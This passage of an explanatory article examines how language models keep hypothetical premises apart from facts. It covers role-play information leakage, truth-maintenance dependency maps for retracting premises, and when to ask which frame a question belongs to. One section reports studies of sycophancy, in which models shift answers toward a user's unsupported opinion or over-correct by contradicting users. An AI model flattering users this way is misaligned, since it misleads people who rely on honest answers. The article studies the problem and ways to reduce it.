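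Eleven open models leaked 67 points above the guessing level when the scene data listed only the languages the character knew, leaving the models to infer what the character understood. A direct flag saying that the character had not understood the speech lowered leakage by 22 points, and a plain sentence saying that the character does not speak the language lowered it by 33. In another experiment, Zhang added a general rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Leakage fell by about 20 points, but use of permitted information also fell by 9 points.

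Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining leakage. When asked outside the role-play whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87 percent of scenes, but they leaked just as much in the scenes they got right. One character reported that the speakers were talking about an envelope, said it couldn't understand a word, and then mentioned the parking lot. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for labels on training material. Models trained on false documents with a disclaimer could identify the disclaimer when asked, but it did little to reduce their belief in the more plausible claims.

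Prompting the models to list what the character could perceive, and then answer from that list, cut leaks by 65 percent and reduced permitted information by only 2 points. The method depended on the list being right. When the character couldn't understand what was said, 91 percent of GLM-4.7-Flash's lists still named the hidden object or place.

Some of the strongest current models need much less help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol leaked at most 1 point above guessing on Zhang's core tests and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4, and both used permitted information about 99 percent of the time or more. So a model can follow a label without getting worse at legitimate requests. But good results in one format may not hold in another. Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 when several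 features of the prompt changed together. A developer who tests "suppose" should also test "imagine", "let's say" and a bare "with a 100 limit", preferably in conversations of different lengths.

### Checking an answer against the opposite premise

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) report in *SWAYed by False Premises* that telling a model to ignore a user's premise is less reliable than making it work through the alternative. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's view whether or not that view is correct. They asked six models a question, such as whether video games make children smarter, and followed it with an opinion that contained no evidence, either "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". Other versions used "probably" or "might".

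Their score, called SWAY, compares the model's answers under the two opinions:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | the user suggests yes) / P(yes | the user suggests no) ]

The full formula adds a tiny constant to both probabilities so that neither can be zero. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference. At 0.30, the model answers yes twice as often when the user suggests yes. At −0.30, it does so half as often, so it tends to contradict the user. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.55 on debate questions with "It is probably the case" and its negative, which means it answered yes about 35 times as often with the first sentence as with the second.

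The plain instruction told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. It helped moderately overall, but it made Llama more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus contradict users more than they did without it. The alternative, a five-step prompt, had the model identify the user's view, consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the user's assumption, and then commit to a final answer. This brought scores close to zero in most cases, including on two sets of questions that its worked examples didn't come from.

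Claude Haiku was an exception. The table shows its average scores on the debate questions and, in brackets, the ratio each score represents.

| How certain the user sounds | No added prompt | Five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Low ("might") | 0.17 (1.5) | −0.081 (0.83) |
| Medium ("probably") | 0.00 (1.0) | −0.242 (0.57) |
| High ("certainly") | −0.35 (0.45) | −0.374 (0.42) |

With the five-step prompt, Haiku contradicted users more as they sounded more certain. The prompt caused only part of this, since Haiku contradicted highly certain users almost as much without it. At medium certainty, Haiku had no bias without the prompt but tended to contradict users with it. In a conversation about motorways, such over-correction could lead an assistant to dispute the real advisory speed of 130 km/h because the user had said "suppose it's 130".

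The worked examples may have contributed. In all ten, the model's first tentative answer goes against the user. Five also describe the user as suggesting that a claim might be true when the user has just said that it isn't. Bhalla and Gligorić didn't test a different set, so it's hard to know how much of Haiku's behaviour comes from imitating these examples.

Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence under the five-step prompt. On 100 debate questions where the user's opinion favoured yes, it agreed about 42 percent of the time with no evidence, 57 to 59 percent with supporting evidence and 28 to 32 percent with opposing evidence. This is useful after a hypothetical because a user may suppose a speed limit in one message and link to an actual change in the law in another.

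All of these were sincere questions about contested matters, and the users were giving opinions, not supposing anything. The prompt would do harm during the imaginary drive because it instructs the model to ignore the assumption the user wants it to use. A developer would need a way to recognise sincere questions and switch the prompt on only for those.

The safest place for a user to put a label is probably in the question itself, as in "In reality, is there a general speed limit on German motorways?" None of these experiments tested that wording, but it puts the label next to the request and makes clear that the question is about the real world. It works only if the user suspects that the premise might affect the answer. If the user later withdraws the limit, telling the model to reassess brings only small gains. The word "suppose" also doesn't mark the arrival time as hypothetical, unless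 something such as a structured record links that time to the premise.

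## Recording premises and the conclusions that depend on them

Labeling a premise doesn't label the conclusions drawn from it. If the user ends the planning session with "forget the 100 limit", a model that drops only the limit will still give 14:51, the arrival time calculated from that limit.

To remove the right statements, an assistant needs a record of what each conclusion depends on. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how to keep such a record for programs whose facts were already in logical form. Developers can now use language models to try this with ordinary conversation.

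### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system is the part of a reasoning program that records why the program holds each belief. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described the basic operation as attaching a justification to a fact. The system uses these justifications to decide which beliefs currently have support, and when one belief changes, it re-examines those that depend on it. Doyle's fuller account, which later work usually cites, appeared in 1979. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, considered the idea of giving this job to an independent module more important than any particular way of doing it.

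*Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) explains the simplest version. The system labels each statement "in" or "out" and draws arrows from premises to the conclusions they justify. To withdraw an assumption, it changes the assumption's label to "out", then follows the arrows forward and changes the label of each conclusion that has no other justification.

This exception keeps the assistant from withdrawing too much. Suppose the plan includes "we'll reach the hotel before reception closes at 20:00", which the assistant derived from the 14:51 arrival. The user has also mentioned that the same drive took eight hours last winter, which would mean arriving at 17:00. Withdrawing the limit removes the 14:51 arrival as a reason, but the eight-hour drive still supports the statement, so it should stay.

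### Withdrawing a premise and denying it

Logicians who study belief revision call a retraction a *contraction*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* defines as removing a statement so that a subset of the earlier beliefs remains. *Expansion* adds a statement and removes nothing. *Revision* adds a statement that conflicts with existing ones and adjusts the rest to restore consistency. Shapiro notes that a system can do this by contracting first and then expanding.

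"Forget the 100 limit" is a contraction, and "make it 120 instead" is a revision. The difference matters when a supposition might be true. If a user says "suppose my flight is two hours late", plans the evening around it and then says "forget that", the assistant doesn't know whether the flight is late. A system that treated every withdrawal as a denial would record that the flight is on time, and the user might rely on that.

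Revision is poorly suited to handling suppositions. If a system added "the limit is 100 km/h" to a store that already contained "Germany has no general limit", it would have to delete the true statement to stay consistent. Contracting the supposition later would not restore the true statement, because contraction only removes statements. The system therefore needs to keep suppositions separate from facts, which is difficult for the most detailed recent attempt to track dependencies in conversation.

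### From messages to a dependency map

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks whether a model's next reply still rests on what the conversation has established. A language model, called the Interpreter, reads each message, picks out the statements in it and assigns one or more of eight operations. A symbolic engine, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then applies the operations to a *dependency map*. A third component summarises the changes in plain language and adds the summary to the model's context.

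The map stores each statement as a separate record, with a standing (active, weakened, abandoned or resolved) and links to the records that support it. Active and resolved records are in good standing. The map also tracks who has committed to which statements, which arguments attack which, and which possible situations the speakers consider plausible.

| Operation | When it applies | Main effect |
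|---|---|---|
| Observe | Someone sincerely asserts something | Adds an active record with no links |
| Hypothesise | Someone proposes an explanation for a surprising observation | Adds an active record linked to its supports |
| Support | Someone gives evidence for a statement | Adds the evidence to that statement's links |
| Undermine | Someone gives evidence against a statement | Changes an active statement to weakened |
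| Revise | Someone explicitly retracts or contradicts a statement | Changes it to abandoned |
| Expand awareness | Someone raises a possibility that was not under discussion | Adds the possibility, without a commitment to it |
| Resolve | The speakers confirm a statement or make a decision | Changes the statement to resolved |
| Question | Someone asks about something unexplained | Adds it to a list of open problems |

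Let Dep(*α*) be the set of records that record *α* directly rests on. Dep\*(*α*) contains *α* and every record the engine can reach from it by following the links repeatedly. *S* is the set of records in good standing. A continuation *c*, meaning a possible next reply, that matches record *α_c* is *grounded* if

Dep\*(*α_c*) ⊆ *S*

A reply is grounded only if it matches a record and every record in the chain is valid. The check needs no language model, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the map.

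The retraction query follows the same links in reverse. For a premise *β*, the one-step query finds the records that cite *β* directly:

Affected(*β*) = {*α* : *β* ∈ Dep(*α*)}

The iterated query starts from that set and keeps adding records that rest on anything already in it:

X₀ = Affected(*β*)

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ {*α* : Dep(*α*) ∩ Xₖ ≠ ∅}

Affected\*(*β*) = X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ …

The engine can stop as soon as a round adds nothing new.

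### The motorway plan as a dependency map

In the motorway example, the map might contain six records.

| Record | Statement | Directly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | The route is 585 km long | nothing |
| *s* | The car leaves at 9:00 | nothing |
| *l* | The limit is 100 km/h | nothing |
| *t* | The drive takes 5 hours 51 minutes | *r*, *l* |
| *a* | The car arrives at 14:51 | *s*, *t* |
| *f* | The fuel stop is 300 km along the route | *r* |

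When the user writes "forget the 100 limit", the Interpreter should choose Revise, and the engine then marks *l* as abandoned. The one-step query finds only *t*, because the arrival time, *a*, doesn't cite the limit directly. An assistant that relied on this query would withdraw the figure of 5 hours 51 minutes but still give 14:51 as the arrival time. The iterated query starts with {*t*}, adds *a* in the next round because *a* depends on *t*, and then finds nothing more. It returns *t* and *a* but not the fuel stop.

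The query only reports these records, so *t* and *a* stay labelled active. If the assistant drafts "you'll arrive at 14:51", the groundedness check still rejects the draft, because it traces *a* to *t* to *l* and finds that *l* is abandoned. A draft about the fuel stop passes, because *f* depends only on *r*.

The result of withdrawing a premise depends on how finely the Interpreter divides the conversation into records. Suppose that with a speed limit of 100 km/h, the car reaches the fuel stop at noon. If one record contains "fuel stop at 300 km, at noon", withdrawing the limit removes the place along with the time, even though the place doesn't depend on the limit. Recording the place and the time separately avoids this.

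The hotel example shows a weakness in the rules. Each record has a single set of links, all of which must lead to records in good standing. Let *h* be the statement that the travellers will reach the hotel before reception closes, and suppose it rests on *a*. When the user mentions last winter's eight-hour drive, Support adds that evidence to the same set. Withdrawing the limit then makes *h* ungrounded, even though last winter's drive alone would be enough to support it. Under this rule, each added piece of evidence is another record whose withdrawal would make the conclusion ungrounded.

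He et al. say that retraction "flags exactly the conclusions that lose support", but this is true only if every link is essential. The older systems that Shapiro describes would keep *h* because they store alternative justifications separately. The map in He et al. allows several records to make the same claim, so it could also keep *h* by giving the second argument its own record, but the Support operation doesn't do this. Language models make a similar mistake when they drop conclusions that other evidence still supports.

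Revise covers both retraction and denial, but it rules out the statement only if the speaker explicitly negates it, so "forget the 100 limit" can remain a contraction. Withdrawal works less well in the part of the map that tracks possible situations, because Observe permanently deletes every situation in which the observed statement is false, and Revise doesn't restore them. If the Interpreter had recorded the limit with Observe, that part of the map would still contain only situations with a 100 km/h limit after the user withdrew it. This doesn't affect the two checks, which use only links and standings.

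### Tests on changing facts

He and colleagues tested the verifier on three benchmarks, none of which is about hypotheticals. Five models answered the questions. The strongest was GPT-4o, which is now old. Each model answered under three conditions: from the raw text, from statements that a retrieval program selected for their similarity to the question, and from the records that the verifier supplied. The table gives the percentage of correct results on two of the benchmarks for the smallest model and GPT-4o. Here the verifier received the updates in structured form, so the Interpreter could not make mistakes.

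| Test | Model | Raw text | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7 | 35.6 | 54.4 |
| | GPT-4o | 47.6 | 50.8 | 62.8 |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| MemAB-FC, one fact needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0 (shortest text only) | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| MemAB-FC, several facts needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
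| | GPT-4o | 6.0 (shortest text only) | 13.0 | 73.8 |

ReviseQA is a set of 930 logic problems. Each has a conclusion that the model must judge again after each of seven edits to the premises, and a problem counts as correct at each stage only if every answer so far is right. The verifier beat retrieval at every stage for all five models. But the retrieval program searched text that already included the edits, so it couldn't confuse the model by returning withdrawn premises. The verifier's lead therefore comes mainly from selecting the relevant premises, which is useful but different from detecting that someone has withdrawn one. ReviseQA also provides little evidence about over-correction because, as *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out, it removes premises only in edits that change the answer.

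MemAB-FC, part of the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, gives the model between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts. Later facts replace 35 to 40 percent of the earlier ones, and the questions ask for current values. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of several. To find out what caused the verifier's improvement, He and colleagues ran the same retrieval program on the current facts only. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on single-fact questions from 70.8 to 98.0 percent, so removing replaced facts accounted for all the gain on those questions. On questions that need several facts, it raised accuracy only from 6.5 to 22.8 percent. The full verifier reached 71.5 percent because it also followed links between facts, for example from a sport to the country that invented it and then to that country's capital. Those links join facts that mention the same thing, not premises and conclusions,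 so the test shows little about how withdrawing a premise affects later conclusions.

Many of the facts are false in the real world. In one stream, rugby union comes from India, and the capital of India changes from New Delhi to Grosseto, a town in Italy. A model scores well by repeating the stream's facts, so the questions are closer to in-frame questions than to sincere ones. The result is good evidence that a maintained record helps a model stay inside a changing set of premises. But the same record could increase carryover if the assistant also used it for questions about the real India. For 61 of the benchmark's 400 harder questions, He and colleagues could trace the expected answer only through a fact that the stream had replaced, so a system that followed every update could lose marks.

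BEAM is closer to ordinary use. It has 20 long conversations with 20 questions about each, and a language model scores the answers from 0 to 1. The Interpreter, GPT-4o, had to find every update in the conversation text. It extracted 53,222 statements and retired 18,696 of them. The answering model then received relevant passages from the conversation and a list of changed statements and their replacements.

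The verifier averaged 0.249 and retrieval 0.202 on questions whose answers depended on a premise the conversation had revised, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the five models. When all the premises still stood, the verifier averaged 0.347 and retrieval 0.353, with no significant difference for any model. The verifier therefore helped somewhat with revised premises without clearly harming the other answers. The scores are still low, and the verifier's own map determined which questions counted as revised, so questions with changes that the Interpreter missed were counted as unrevised.

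In the BEAM test, a statement by the assistant cannot replace something the user has committed to. This rule would be useful for hypotheticals. If the assistant mistakenly went back to using 130 km/h halfway through the imaginary drive, the user's 100 km/h would stay active in the map.

He and colleagues tested the iterated query separately, on dependencies known in advance. In 64 scenarios from medical and financial case files, it found all 198 affected steps with no false alarms. The one-step query found 66 and got the whole set right in only 13 scenarios. This difference shows why the engine needs to follow indirect links. The perfect score shows little more than that the program works as designed, because the correct answers were the steps reachable through the given links.

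GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of about 550 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Given the whole case file of about 51,000 tokens, it got 61 right and included one unnecessary step in each of the other three. For a short planning session, asking a good model which statements depend on the limit may work as well as a formal engine, provided the model is given the chain.

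### Errors and costs in building the record

The engine can follow only the links the Interpreter gives it, and the Interpreter's accuracy depends heavily on how people express a change. In ReviseQA, where the edits are explicit, GPT-4o recorded a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise. Replacing the structured updates with GPT-4o's reading changed the answering models' scores by at most 2.3 points.

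People are less explicit in conversation. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn discussion in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. One engineer says "I don't think so. The error type is wrong" to abandon the theory that a shared database is causing the login errors, and the Interpreter has to recognise this as a retraction. The next table shows how often four models identified exactly the right operations when given full definitions and periodic summaries of the map. In the four key turns, a statement's standing changed or a new possibility came up.

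| Interpreter | All 13 turns | Four key turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 0% |

All four models did worse on the key turns, where a mistake can leave a withdrawn premise active. Exact agreement is a strict standard because a turn can involve several operations, and one missing label makes the whole turn wrong. On a measure that gives partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83 out of 1 on the key turns and GPT-4o scored 0.74. In a second scripted discussion, about choosing software, Claude labeled 75 percent of the key turns exactly right. These figures are rough because each script had only four key turns and each model had only five runs. Current models would probably do better.

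Besides choosing the right operation, a model has to work out which conclusions rest on which premises, and He and colleagues didn't directly measure how well models do this in natural conversation. A missing link would leave 14:51 in place after the retraction, while a false link from the limit to the fuel stop would make the assistant discard the stop. The groundedness check also assumes that the system has matched the reply to the right record, which is easy for "14:51" but harder for "we'll be there mid-afternoon".

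Once the map exists, a retraction query takes less than half a microsecond, even for a conversation of 2,000 turns. On MemAB-FC, the verifier sent the answering model only 97 to 174 tokens per question, compared with 753 to 811 for retrieval and up to 114,500 for the full text.

Building the map uses the most tokens. The Interpreter used 96,600 tokens to process a stream of about 6,000 and 494,700 to process one of about 32,000, or roughly sixteen tokens for every token of text. Compared with reading the full text for each question, the verifier makes up for these tokens after about 16 questions. Retrieval uses far fewer tokens than reading the full text, and saving some 600 to 700 tokens per question would take at least 135 questions to offset building the map for the shorter stream and about 700 for the longer one. The benchmark has 200 questions about each stream. A user who plans one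 imaginary drive will ask far fewer, so a developer would have to justify the extra tokens by the errors the map prevents.

### Premises that everyone knows are false

The motorway example assumed that the Interpreter could add the 100 km/h limit to the map, but none of the operations properly allows this. Observe requires a sincere assertion, and a user who supposes a limit isn't asserting that there is one. Hypothesise requires a statement that explains something surprising and that the speaker doesn't already believe to be false. The imaginary limit explains nothing, and the user may know it doesn't exist. Expand awareness can introduce the idea of a limit, but it doesn't create a record that the travel time can depend on.

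The Interpreter would probably choose Observe or Hypothesise anyway, and either would make the limit an active record. This causes no trouble during the planning, but afterwards the verifier can accept a false answer to a sincere question or reject a correct one, because it tests whether a reply follows from the conversation. Suppose the user moves on without withdrawing the limit and sincerely asks when the friend should expect the car tomorrow. The answer "14:51" passes the check because every record behind it is still active. If the user asks for the real speed limit, the correct answer, that Germany has no general one, may match nothing in the map, and the verifier would then reject it as ungrounded.

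A ninth operation, Suppose, could fix much of this. It would create a record that no one has to believe and attach a *scope label* naming the frame in which the record holds. Conclusions would inherit the label, so 14:51 and the limit would both be labeled "imaginary drive", while the fuel stop would have no label.

Assumption-based truth maintenance already works in nearly this way. Shapiro explains that the system stores each conclusion with the set or sets of assumptions it depends on, and keeps a list of the assumptions currently in force. (Shapiro calls this list the "current context", which here doesn't mean the text a model reads.) A conclusion is available if all the assumptions in at least one of its sets are on the list. The assistant can therefore use 14:51 only while the imaginary limit is on the list, but it can still use the fuel stop after the limit is removed. The statement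 about the hotel also remains available, because its second set, which contains last winter's drive, doesn't include the limit. The system can mark "no general limit" and "a limit of 100 km/h" as contradictory and prevent both from being on the list at once, so the real fact stays stored but off the list during the imaginary drive.

With this approach, the user doesn't have to retract anything. A sincere question removes the limit from the list, and "back to the imaginary trip" restores it, with 14:51 still stored. The groundedness check would need a different rule for sincere questions. It would reject a reply that rests on a supposition but accept one that matches no record, because the model may have learned the fact in training. He et al. did not test a scope label, so its effect on carryover and frame compliance is unknown.

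Doyle adds the *conditional proof*, a record that supports the claim that one belief follows from others, whether or not those others are true. "If the limit is 100 km/h, the car arrives at 14:51" can therefore go into the map without a scope label. If the user later asks where 14:51 came from, the assistant can answer truthfully without returning to the hypothetical.

Storing every set of assumptions can take a lot of memory. McAllester warns that the number of sets can grow exponentially, and ten suppositions have 1,024 possible combinations. A program can instead keep a stack of premises, adding a supposition on top, computing what follows, and undoing those results when it removes the supposition. This suits a story within a story, because the inner premises are removed first. With only one premise, such as an imaginary speed limit, either method takes little memory or computation.

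Other systems that track dialogue also lack a way to suppose something. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform called PERSUASIO, which records what each side has committed to. A language model sorts each sentence into one of six moves: claim, why, concede, retract, since (giving a reason) and question. Claims add statements to the speaker's store of commitments, and retractions remove them. The organisers assign each debater a left- or right-wing position to argue, so the store can contain statements that nobody has to believe. But none of the six moves fits a debater who says "suppose you're right about immigration; your policy would still fail". If the model recorded this as conceding the opponent's original claim, the debater would immediately lose the debate.

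He and colleagues also compared their verifier with six systems for memory and reasoning in conversations. Some of these update or invalidate old facts, though memory stores can also keep superseded ones. Generative Agents, which simulates characters, and VISTA, which reconstructs the reasoning in a finished conversation, record links between conclusions and evidence. According to He and colleagues, none of the six determines which indirect conclusions lose their support when someone withdraws a premise.

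Even with scope labels on every record, the assistant still has to work out which frame a question belongs to.

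## Asking which frame a question belongs to

After the planning session, the user asks, "How long does the drive take?" Even an assistant that has labelled the premise and recorded everything that depends on it can't tell which trip the user means, because the question fits both the imaginary trip, which takes 5.85 hours, and the real one, which takes about 4.5.

The assistant can choose a frame silently and reply, "5.85 hours." It can ask, "With the imaginary limit, or in reality?" Or it can give both answers, "5.85 hours under your supposed limit, about 4.5 at the advisory speed." Choosing silently is quickest, but the user may never notice a wrong choice, because either figure is believable for a 585 km drive.

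### When a question is worth its cost

Let *q* be the probability that the question is sincere. *L₁* is the cost of answering a sincere question in-frame, *L₂* the cost of answering an in-frame question as if it were sincere, and *a* the cost of asking, all in the same unit. An in-frame answer is wrong only if the question was sincere, so its expected cost is *qL₁*. A sincere answer has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L₂*. If the user replies clearly, asking removes both risks, so the assistant should ask when

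min(*qL₁*, (1 − *q*)*L₂*) > *a*

Suppose *L₁* = 10, *L₂* = 2 and *a* = 0.5. *L₁* is larger because a user may rely on 5.85 hours for a real journey, but will probably notice the mistake if given 4.5 hours in the middle of the imaginary plan.

| *q* | Answer in-frame | Answer sincerely | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.5 | Answer in-frame |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
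| 0.7 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Answer sincerely |

With these losses, asking is worthwhile whenever *q* is between 0.05 and 0.75. Asking helps most at *q* = 1/6, where either answer given without asking has an expected loss of 1.67. If the loss from asking is greater than 1.67, for instance because the user is driving and has to speak every reply, the assistant should never ask.

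The rule is a special case of the value of information, an older idea in decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models and defines a question's value as the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The model asks only if this value exceeds the burden of asking. In the motorway case, the expected loss is the smaller of the two products if the model acts now and zero if it acts after a clear reply, so the question's value equals the smaller product.

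A clarifying question is useless if every possible reply leads to the same answer, a point *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes in more general terms. If the user asks how far it is to Berlin and the answer is 585 km in both frames, an assistant that asks which frame they mean is wasting their time. It can avoid this by first checking whether its answer depends on the premise. Ask2Decide, a benchmark described in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), tests for such unnecessary questions. It computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan and includes control facts that leave the plan unchanged.

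The harder part is estimating *q*. Dong and colleagues had models estimate such probabilities in tasks that included guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease. The estimates were fairly accurate for animals and less so for diseases, but the method still matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on a mix of the two tasks, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so the model was still asking questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty.

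Some errors in *q* matter much more than others. If the true value is 0.7 and the model estimates 0.9, it answers sincerely, with an expected loss of 0.6, which is barely worse than asking. If it estimates 0.02, perhaps because the last forty messages were all about the imaginary trip, it answers in-frame, with an expected loss of 7. A model that treats earlier context as relevant by default is more likely to make the second error.

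### Answering both ways

Let *b* be the loss from a reply that covers both frames, including the extra reading and the risk that the user picks up the wrong figure. Answering both ways beats asking when *b* < *a*, and it beats choosing silently when *b* is below the smaller of *qL₁* and (1 − *q*)*L₂*. For a reply that gives two drive times, *b* might be 0.1. Giving both would then be best for any *q* between 0.01 and 0.95, including *q* = 0.7, where asking was best under the first rule.

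The cost rises with the length of the answer. If the user asks for a full timetable with fuel and lunch stops, two versions could easily be more trouble than one short question. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, express this by charging for each word. They trained a model to choose among guessing, answering several readings and asking, with the reward

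*R* = accuracy − *α* × (questions asked) − *β* × (words in the answer)

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. Asking a question is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than *α*, and covering several readings is worthwhile if the gain exceeds *β* times the number of added words. The second drive time and the labels add about ten words to "5.85 hours". At *β* = 0.7, one of the values used in training, the penalty for those words is about 7 points. If both responses would make the answer equally accurate, covering both readings is better than asking at *α* = 20 but worse at *α* = 2.

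Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list each interpretation of a question with its answer. On questions about a passage, its answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct ones, compared with 75.1 for an earlier method that asks for clarification. The two methods used different base models, so listing interpretations may not explain the whole difference. Human reviewers judged that about 90 percent of the interpretations explained their answers.

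The model was weak on clear questions, where only 40.7 percent of the answers it listed were correct, mostly because it added readings nobody intended. Training didn't cause this, since the same model scored 40.6 percent when it was only prompted to list readings. A frame question normally has just two readings, which should limit the problem, but in fiction even one needless real-world answer would be disruptive.

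### How often models ask

Without special training, models seldom ask users what they mean. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied *grounding*, which is how people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. They used a model to label turns in WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and in logs from Bing Chat. Users clarified something in 6 percent of their turns, and the models did so in 2 percent of theirs.

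This comparison is between users and assistants, whose jobs differ. In MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of turns, so the low rate alone doesn't prove that models ask too little. The rate of user corrections is stronger evidence. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with a model and 3 percent with a human assistant, though the tasks were not the same.

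Early grounding failures also predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user would have to correct the assistant or reword a request was 12 percent in the first turn and 30 percent immediately after a turn where this had happened. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 percent. A difficult request could cause both failures, so the figures don't show that one caused the other. But if a model chooses the wrong frame in a hypothetical without asking, that choice could well cause later errors, because its earlier replies are part of the input for later ones.

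Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening prompts from WildChat. Seven models responded appropriately to 96 percent of the prompts that needed no clarification or follow-up question, but to only 2 percent of those that did. A partial fix was to have a second model predict from the prompt alone whether the user would run into trouble and, if so, tell the assistant to ask a question. This brought Llama 3.1 8B to 54 percent overall, compared with an average of 23 percent for the seven models. The test probably overstates how well this method works, because Shaikh and colleagues used the same kind of predictor to select the prompts.

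Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But when the task was just to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95 percent of the time, and the highest rate of clarifying questions was about 5 percent. The models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest).

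Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask for clarification even less often. A planning session could have a similar effect, since it gives the model a ready answer, 5.85 hours. Telling the model to ask whenever it judges a question ambiguous wouldn't be a good remedy, because users would get many needless questions. Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous, particularly without the passages.

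### Training models to ask

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, assigned explicit point values to answers and questions, much like those in the decision rule. A shopper refers to an item, such as a jacket, and the model must identify it. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model asked in 51.9 percent of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9 percent of the ambiguous ones. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart.

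After training on the choices of a program that was given the right item, the model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and its average rose to 0.938. The prompt listed the candidate items, and a clear case had only one, so the model needed to learn little more than to ask when the list had several. An assistant with a good dependency map might have a similar advantage. The map could show that two frames give different drive times, so the assistant would only have to judge how likely each meaning is.

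Without such a list, the task is much harder. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models on questions about financial tables, where a user might ask for a figure without giving the year. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a correct final answer and adds two further signals. To judge whether a question was useful, it compares how probable the correct answer is to a frozen copy of the model with and without the user's reply:

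gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

The other signal concerns when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question and gets 0 for answering one directly. The table compares different methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model, with scores from 0 to 1 measuring word overlap with the correct answer.

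| Method | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| CIGAsk without the signal for when to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |

When a prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it did so more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on conversations that contained clarifying questions improved its answers, but it still didn't ask any. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) also found that imitating examples wasn't enough. On a writing task, reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 0.50 to 0.65, while fine-tuning on example conversations lowered it to 0.46.

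CIGAsk asks for clarification on 26 percent of clear questions. Clear questions are far more common than ambiguous ones, so if 16 percent of questions are ambiguous, as in this dataset, about three in five of the model's requests for clarification are needless. Dropping the signal for when to ask nearly eliminates needless requests, but the model then misses most of the ambiguous cases. Most messages in ordinary chats don't follow a hypothetical, so a model that asks which frame a question belongs to would need an even lower rate of needless requests.

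The wording of the question matters too. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. CIGAsk instead asked which period the user meant and got the right figure. The question "With the imaginary limit, or in reality?" is similarly specific.

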